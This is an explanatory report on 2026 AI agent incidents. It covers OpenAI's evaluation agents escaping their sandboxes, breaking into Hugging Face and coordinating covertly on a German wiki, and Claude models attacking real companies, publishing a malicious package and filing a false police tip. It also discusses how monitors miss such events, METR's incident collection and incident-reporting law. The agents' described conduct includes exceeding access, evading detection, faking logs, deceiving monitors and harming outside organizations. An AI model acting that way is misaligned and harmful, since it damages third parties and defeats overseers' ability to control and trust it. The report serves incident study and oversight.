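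OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an account at another company. They made a routine request that Hugging Face revoke these, and learned on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. As Willison points out, OpenAI learned that it was responsible by trying to report stolen credentials. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack on its own, since it had the server's address. But the two companies identified the event within a day of comparing their evidence, which United and the FAA never did in 1974.

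OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described a chain of events that began with the evaluation, and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI did not mention the message board, the June alert or the compromised server. It called its findings preliminary. OpenAI described the events of May at Black Hat in early August, and disclosed the decision of 27 June in its technical report on 26 August. Only then could readers learn that the escape, which had seemed sudden in July, followed three missed signals. The record was still incomplete. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier incident that OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it.

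### Why the signals did not add up

On three occasions, OpenAI's staff took the first step of recognition by noticing the events. Twice they also traced the events to agents in a particular evaluation, but they did not treat the events as parts of one problem.

This was partly because the knowledge was scattered. The team in May knew agents were leaving messages and getting onto the internet. The on-call staff in June knew agents were using the message board to move through the network. The responders in July knew agents could seize control of a shared server. Together, these observations show that the agents could cooperate despite being isolated, leave their sandboxes and take over the systems around them. OpenAI has not identified anyone who knew all of this before the restart.

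How staff classified what they saw also mattered. OpenAI says that the behaviour of agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A security team usually looks for an outside attacker, but these attackers were agents the company was testing. The events also didn't look like a typical safety problem, such as a released model giving a customer dangerous advice.

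Unlike the unreported near collision at La Guardia, the event of 5 July fitted an existing category very well, and the staff handled it as a security incident. By the standards of a security incident, responders could reasonably consider the matter settled once they had closed the hole, revoked the credentials and rebuilt the server. The procedure didn't require anyone to ask why agents with separate tasks had been helping one another, or whether they would do it again.

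A defender of OpenAI could object that it is much easier to tell which alerts mattered now that the timeline is known, and that a company testing hacking agents must expect some alarms. The agents' escape in July also relied on a flaw that was new to OpenAI, so the repair of 5 July did close the route it was meant to close.

The objection has some force for the signal in May. A note from one agent to another could have seemed like a mere oddity, though the forbidden internet access should have worried someone. The objection is weaker for 27 June, because the responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. It is weakest for the restart on 7 July, because OpenAI could have suspected a second flaw without knowing what it was. Its agents had just found a serious flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about, and OpenAI was about to give thousands more agents the same kind of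 test, with access to the same kind of server.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, published the same day, goes slightly further and says that they "should have".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running in July, they would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, OpenAI has tested them on the same incident it used to improve them, and they may do less well on an unfamiliar one. A warning a day before the Hugging Face breach could also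 have come too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents had entered on 9 July.

Paging someone also helps only if that person acts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool worked and responders understood much of what it had found, but the evaluation continued. Better monitoring would have improved detection, which was already the step OpenAI did best.

The change most relevant to 27 June is a new rule that responders must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, somebody had to make a case for stopping. Now the activity stops unless somebody can justify continuing, and "this is only a hacking test" would not be enough, because the port sweep was real. Half an hour would also have been fast enough to matter in July, when almost twelve hours passed between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's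 secrets and the first command that agents ran on its servers. However, the rule applies only if the alert counts as severe, and a port sweep during a hacking evaluation might not have.

OpenAI is therefore also listing the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, so a message board like the one in May would now be a reason to escalate even if no security tool had flagged it. The new protocol, which OpenAI is adding to its existing plan for AI safety incidents, will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause or restart a run. OpenAI is building tools to stop whole classes of evaluation at once, and systems to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged do not answer.

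These measures fit the incident closely, as measures written after an incident usually do. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different, and a list of triggers can only include behaviour that somebody has thought of. The restart is the hardest part to fix with a list. OpenAI stopped on 5 July but started again two days later because it believed the problem was solved. The new protocol will make clear who can approve a restart, but OpenAI has not said what that person must find out first. In July, that person would have needed to know what the agents had been writing to one another.

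## AI incidents discovered only by searching later

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own records for anything similar. By the next day it had found three break-ins that nobody at the company had known about, the earliest from April.

### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organizations. All six were hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden flag from a fictional target. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the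 connection open without either company knowing.

In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the application was real.

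Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI had caught the malicious package, but software registries remove malware routinely and don't need to find out who wrote it.

Anthropic could have found all this sooner, because it had the transcripts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company closely monitored only some high-risk evaluations, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can show how a model usually behaves, but it is a poor way to find six runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognize what the transcript showed.

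### The incident the first search missed

A fourth break-in predated the others. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task during another of Irregular's exercises, then broke into third-party systems.

Anthropic's July review missed an incident because the AI agent searching the transcripts overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on the agent to search a very large volume of material so that it could disclose quickly. Staff found the set in August while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic might not have found the gap if it had not invited outside investigators.

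Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts, including records from its hacking research team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs, and logs of agents that other agents had started. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

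That is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet. It is less informative about a model that misbehaved entirely inside Anthropic's own network, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July, because such a model might never have connected to a public address.

The searches also found less serious events. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of without compromising any outside system. Anthropic found these precursors because it was looking for break-ins.

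In October, Anthropic reported more incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip seems to have done little damage, but a false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person. The police were best placed to check whether it had.

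### A message board on a German wiki

While Anthropic was assembling its transcripts for METR, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three colleagues were finding traces of OpenAI's agents on the public web. The four outside researchers had no access to any company's transcripts. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether other AI agents had left traces online, and where.

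*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how researchers narrowed the search. A developer who wants agents to read the web without writing to it may allow them only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, but some old software also accepts changes through GET requests. The researchers asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software have this flaw, and its list included early wikis. When they asked for specific examples, it named UseModWiki, a program first released more than 20 years ago.

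The trail led to DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Since May, AI agents had made thousands. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports more than 15,000 edits, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents seem to have been working on timed research questions, and they left one another answers. They also exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection.

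A moderator of the wiki was the first person known to have noticed. In Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and on 2 June the moderator started cleaning them up as spam. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in seven days. On 19 June one of them worked out that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

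The moderator had noticed within nine days, faster than anyone at Anthropic or the companies Claude attacked. But people usually delete spam without investigating it. About half of the spammers used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone can use a name like "OpenAIResearcher" on a wiki, and only an unusually curious volunteer would have asked whether the spammers were a leading AI company's agents. The Philadelphia tip was also classed as spam.

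It is harder to establish when OpenAI noticed. SiliconANGLE reports that the wiki's records show visits from OpenAI's network addresses from 21 June. The editing stopped the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the activity and shut the agents down, although another burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July. Seetharaman and Satter, citing two people familiar with the matter, report only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before it became public on 4 September. Both accounts could be true if the staff who stopped the agents in June did not tell senior people what they had found. Nolan notes that OpenAI's statement did not give a date.

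The date matters because, if the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI shut down one improvised message board on 22 June, five days before an alert led other staff to a second one on the Artifactory server. Two message boards in a week would have been good evidence that the agents had a general habit of finding places to talk. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) later asked OpenAI to explain how it "failed to notice" nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites. OpenAI may well have noticed them, in which case it failed to respond properly to what it knew.

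OpenAI later said it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already described publicly. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some investigators at the company had wanted to look into such activity more widely, and that others, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation.

The moderator had deleted the agents' pages, but the outside researchers could rebuild them because the wiki keeps old versions in its edit history. They could not read the agents' private reasoning, which only OpenAI held, so they inferred from the usernames, network addresses and style of the messages that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed this after the researchers published.

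### More sites within days

Once the researchers released their data, other people knew what to search for. Agents had often left the same string of text on several sites, or used the same names while working on the same obscure question, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Within five days, six separate groups of investigators had found more sites. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman write that they could not verify every claim, but that all the investigators they spoke to had counted more than ten. One counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23.

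The sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts schoolteacher in 2008 and link-shortening services at two universities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, adds that agents collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to download public crime statistics from the FBI, writing one person's key into a public log in the process.

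Most of these incidents were a nuisance rather than a serious intrusion. But a count based on this search could be too low. Investigators could find agents that wrote in public, in plain text, on sites that keep a history. They would have missed agents that left messages somewhere private or on a site that discards old versions. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not been in touch. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

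The table gives each event's detection delay, which is the time until someone able to respond discovered it. Some dates are known only to the month.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | 6 to 8 months |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model break into three organizations | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, 24 July | Under 4 months each |
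| Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | July 2026 | Anthropic | About 2 months, including the time to report it |
| OpenAI's agents post on DseWiki | From 24 May 2026 | The moderator, 2 June | 9 days |
| | | OpenAI, probably by 21 June | About 4 weeks |
| | | Outside researchers, late August | About 3 months |

The wiki has three rows because the moderator, OpenAI and the researchers each found it and could respond in different ways. The moderator could delete pages but not stop the agents, OpenAI could stop the agents, and the researchers could do neither but could tell everyone else.

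### Six runs in 141,006

Developers should probably have a machine read every transcript as it is produced, but the arithmetic is less favorable than it looks.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Suppose a monitor catches all six and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless runs, which sounds like a very good monitor. It will raise about 1,410 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is then

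6 / (6 + 1,410) ≈ 0.4%

or one in 236. This is the base-rate problem: when the thing sought is rare enough, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to be wrong about only one harmless run in 23,500.

Someone then has to review the alarms. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a flagged transcript can be very long. At an hour each, reviewing 1,416 alarms would take one person about 35 working weeks. A company could do this after a scandal, but it would be much harder to sustain every month, especially once the reviewer has learned from experience that the next alarm is almost certainly a false alarm.

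People dismiss real problems even when those problems are far more common than the break-ins were. During a pause in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to reward hacking. That is over 2,000 times the rate of break-ins among the evaluation runs. Yet Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

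A second monitor could check the alarms from the first. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the 1,410 false alarms fall to about 14, which a person can read in two days. But each monitor may miss real incidents. If each catches 90% of them, the pair catches 81%, or about five of the six.

But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that they might not. It tried out new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor believed it. A second monitor reading the same reasoning might well believe it too. (Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch these behaviours reliably.)

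A better second check would use different evidence. If a run is supposed to have no internet access, a successful connection to an outside address is suspicious whatever the model wrote about it. The scan of 481 million transcripts worked somewhat like this. A mechanical search looked for addresses, and Claude then read the transcripts it flagged. The second stage had to be done by a machine, because a person reading one transcript per minute would have needed more than 70 working years to get through the 9.2 million flagged by the first. Even if Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those, people would still have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

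The problem also eases if the monitor looks for precursors as well as break-ins, because precursors are more common. By Corcoran's tenfold rule of thumb, six break-ins would imply about 600 events two steps less severe, such as a model that reached the internet and did nothing with it. If a monitor caught all 600 and wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining runs, about 30% of its flags would be correct. The figure of 600 is invented, but including more common events would still raise the share of correct flags. A reviewer who finds something real in every third or fourth flagged transcript is much more likely to keep reading carefully.

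False alarms are also less disruptive in a later search than in a live one. Anthropic's new live classifier blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person, so a 1% error rate would have ended about 1,410 harmless runs. Engineers who keep getting interrupted will press for a less sensitive alarm. In a search of old transcripts, a false alarm only takes time to read. Developers can therefore make the later search more sensitive than the live monitor, but they need both because the later search can't stop actions that have already happened.

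### Why anyone looked

Few other fields could have made these discoveries. A transcript includes the reasons the model gave at the time, though these may be unreliable. The stored data that the NTSB reviewed after the collision near Reagan National could not show what the pilots had been thinking.

Investigators can also rerun a model from a chosen moment, which crash investigators can't do with a pilot. Anthropic did this with the research model that stopped once it realized its target was real. In July the company had been somewhat encouraged that this model stopped, because it was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, and the company concluded that the good ending may have been luck.

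An AI near miss that everyone overlooked in April may still be found later if developers keep the transcripts and search in the right place. Anthropic at first did not search in the right place. Late discovery also helps the victims much less. An organization that learns in July that someone stole its credentials in April has spent three months believing they were safe.

The larger weakness is that somebody has to decide to search. Anthropic found the three break-ins in only a day and could have done the same search in May, but it had no reason to until OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Von Arx and colleagues also started looking because of the attack OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic has since urged other developers to do similar reviews, and it is extending its own monitoring so that the next search doesn't have to wait for an event to prompt it.

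If OpenAI's repair of its server on 5 July had worked, its agents could not have got out again, and Hugging Face would have had no intruders to report. OpenAI would have had a near miss that it could keep to itself. Anthropic would then have had no announcement to react to, and the transcripts from January and April might still be unread.

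## What AI incident databases include and leave out

Public databases of AI incidents could not have included Anthropic's four break-ins until the company announced them. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and belongs to the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely on published accounts, mostly news articles. Human editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database, while language models choose those in the OECD's monitor.

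### Near misses in the AI Incident Database

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. The AI's part counts as important if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The word "alleged" is there because the editors record what public sources report and do not investigate. They keep a separate list of "issues", which are risks that have not yet led to any event.

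The database includes a near miss only if the AI system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system stopped it. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

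Without a rule excluding events that built-in safeguards stopped, every action a safety filter blocked could count as an incident. But the rule also excludes the kind of event that aviation investigators find informative. An airliner's collision-avoidance system is a built-in safeguard, and the NTSB still counted how often it had ordered pilots to climb or descend near Reagan National. People can use such counts to tell how much depends on a safeguard.

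The editors also normally leave out model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequences. Together, the two rules exclude most near misses involving AI agents under evaluation. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and the sandbox stops it, a built-in safeguard has contained a failure inside a test, so the event would probably not qualify even if the developer published a full account. Near misses on public roads are more likely to be included. For example, the May to July entries in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) include a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic.

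In an early classification of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 15 were near misses, 41 were cases of harm and 44 were unclear. Corcoran's rule of thumb is that near misses are about ten times as common as accidents. If that is even roughly right, a complete record would contain far more near misses than harms.

Somebody also has to publish the event. In late October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, during tests by a company called Trajectory Labs. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 1828 because Epoch AI published a report about it. The one exception to the need for publication is a "variant", a new case that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. People can submit a variant even if nobody has reported it elsewhere, but only after the first case of its kind has become public.

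### How the OECD's monitor labels the news

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the four kinds of harm that can make an event an incident: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Globaia's *The Risks*, an online guide to AI risk, summarizes the more severe grades from the OECD's May 2024 definitions paper.

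| OECD term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the four harms |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that causes death or serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and tests or exceeds its ability to cope |
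| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

A near miss that harms nobody is a hazard under this scheme. But many near misses do some harm, as the intrusion into Hugging Face did. The monitor labels these as incidents, and the label does not show whether they came close to something much worse.

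The labelling is automatic. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles in each group, and the group gets the most common label. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

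The hazard category can include near misses, but much of it consists of warnings. News outlets report many speeches about AI risk and very few near misses. Of 17 consecutive entries from 12 to 14 September 2026 in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, nine were incidents and eight were hazards, and none of the eight hazards was a near miss. Most were warnings or appeals from figures such as China's minister of state security and the UN's human rights chief. One was the launch of Meta's Muse agent, and another was the news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to slow down AI development for the sake of safety.

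### The German wiki, "spring 2024"

DseWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, is a useful test of the monitor because the facts are easy to check. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the takeover to "spring 2024", but the agents began posting there on 24 May 2026. Seetharaman and Satter's headline gave the date as "this spring", and the model that wrote the summary probably added the year. Anyone using these summaries to study when agents began escaping their developers' control would date this case two years too early.

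The label was correct, and the reasons given for it, harm to property and disruption of an online community, were reasonable. But the monitor has a second entry on the same takeover. That entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, justifies the label partly by describing the wiki as "critical online infrastructure", which is an odd description of a little-used site for programmers. It also covers the attack on Hugging Face, so the monitor's entries do not correspond one-to-one with events.

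Anyone comparing the summary with any of the articles would have noticed the wrong date at once, though one error is not enough to estimate the error rate across thousands of entries. The OECD warns users that the monitor may contain errors and that it does not independently verify what the news outlets report.

### Why the totals differ

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual report on AI, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual count stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

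Part of the gap exists because the monitor automatically scans news in many languages, while the AI Incident Database depends on people, who work more slowly and find English-language stories more easily.

Duplicate entries widen the gap between the databases' counts. The AI Incident Database has a single record of the Hugging Face intrusion, *Incident 1604*, to which editors have attached 12 reports. The OECD's monitor has at least five entries, from *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) on 21 July to *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) on 6 August. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage will probably become a separate event. A story that keeps developing, as the most important ones do, is therefore counted several times.

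People also compare counts that use different units. Globaia says the AI Incident Database has more than 5,000 entries, but the database had numbered its incidents only up to 1828 by mid-November 2026. Globaia was probably counting news reports.

The OECD's total fell from about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 to about 17,048 in a listing that included events from two days later. The OECD is relabelling its older entries, which may explain the fall. Its methodology page gives the rate of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

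### What a rising count leaves open

The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. To see what might have caused the rise, it helps to write the count as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share that become public × share that editors add

Any of the four can raise the total, and the last one clearly did in 2026. Atherton counted 108 new entries in the database in the three months to the end of January and 148 in the three months to the end of July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then searched back through the local press for earlier cases. The new entries record incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored, but they are not evidence that Kosovo had become more dangerous, as Atherton warns.

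More use also produces more incidents. If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025 and reporting habits stayed the same, the average use became safer even though the count rose. Airlines know how far they carry passengers, so changes in aviation safety can be separated from growth in travel. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be the hours they spend running with access to something they could damage. Hours would probably be better than runs, because one run may last a minute and another more than a day. Anthropic's review of its evaluations came close to a proper rate, because the company knew how many runs it had searched. Only a developer can produce such a figure, and it would have to search equally carefully every year to measure a trend.

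Outsiders have only weak ways to estimate how often AI incidents occur. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if there were many more articles about new products. A survey reported by Stanford HAI is better because its data come from organizations instead of headlines. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident, though among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey still includes only incidents that organizations noticed, and it does not adjust for how much AI they used.

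The raw number of incidents is the right measure for some purposes. If AI use doubles and the risk per use stays the same, twice as many people get hurt, and hospitals and police have to deal with all of them. But the total combines very different dangers. Of the 148 new entries, 27 concerned scams and fraud, 25 concerned influence operations, and 11 concerned agents, cybersecurity and misuse of operational systems. A wave of voice-cloning scams could double the total, and that increase would not be evidence about whether developers were losing control of their agents.

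### What the databases are good for

Atherton and McGregor accept most of these limits. They say the database is strongest when people use it as "a map of documented events", and warn against treating incident counts as safety rates. The entry for Incident 1604, for example, brings together the two companies' disclosures, press coverage and a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published in September. It also links to a similar case in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images on outside sites. An investigator with a new case can start with the database instead of a web search.

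Such searches work only if editors describe similar events in the same words. The editors of the AI Incident Database use the term "AI agent systems" when the evidence shows an AI taking consequential actions over several steps, whatever the manufacturer calls its product. American aviation missed causes that controllers' errors and pilots' errors had in common when it filed the two in separate databases. A shared vocabulary makes that less likely.

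Legislators and journalists can use the records too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity. Its results have appeared in the *2026 World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine. A legislator proposing a rule on AI agents can cite named cases with sources, which is more persuasive than a forecast. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining reports from the public with voluntary and mandatory reports from industry, all in a standard format.

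### METR's 44 incidents

In February and March 2026, METR went directly to AI companies for information beyond public accounts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). They appeared far from able to keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

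For the report, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents had acted clearly against their users' intentions. In some, agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR did not require any harm, so its collection can include near misses and precursors that the AI Incident Database's rules exclude. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by searching public sources for real cases.

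Very few of the 44 came from the companies' private records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of the models. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
- 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three.
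- 2 came from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity.

No Google or Meta models appear in the public cases, so Anthropic's models look far worse behaved by this count. This may be only because Anthropic publishes more. A company could improve its apparent record by describing fewer incidents.

METR graded each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and how much it had done to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent had done some of both, and in five it had taken steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear in any incident database.

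METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. Companies had missed at least one, the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found only in August.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically. A company that did so could record the attempts that its sandboxes stopped, which the AI Incident Database would normally exclude, and compare the number of attempts with the number of hours its agents had run.

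## Which AI events have to be reported

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state, even if nobody outside the company has heard of them. Databases built from news articles miss incidents that never became public. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state agency that receives these reports decided that the law did not apply.

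### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has since been followed by similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The definition covers four kinds of incident.

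| Critical safety incident | Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident | No, because the damage was far smaller |
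| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

A government would probably learn of 50 deaths without a reporting law, and Arnold and Llerena complain that a law with so high a bar adds little to what everyone would know anyway. While SB 53 was still a bill, a press release on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The Hugging Face intrusion was arguably both. But under the law as passed, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

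A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a report need only give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year.

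### The intrusion and the deception clause

Only the fourth kind could cover a near miss, and an event has to satisfy every part of it at once.

The first part is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents' behavior qualified. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may just have been using every means available, and nothing public showed that they had tried to hide it. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research have since found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents also attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get cheated answers past a scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. That looks a lot like an attempt to deceive the developer, even though many of the agents described it openly in their reasoning.

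The second part excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* applies this exclusion to the whole episode because the agents were taking a safety test. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, which fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking of particular target programs, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

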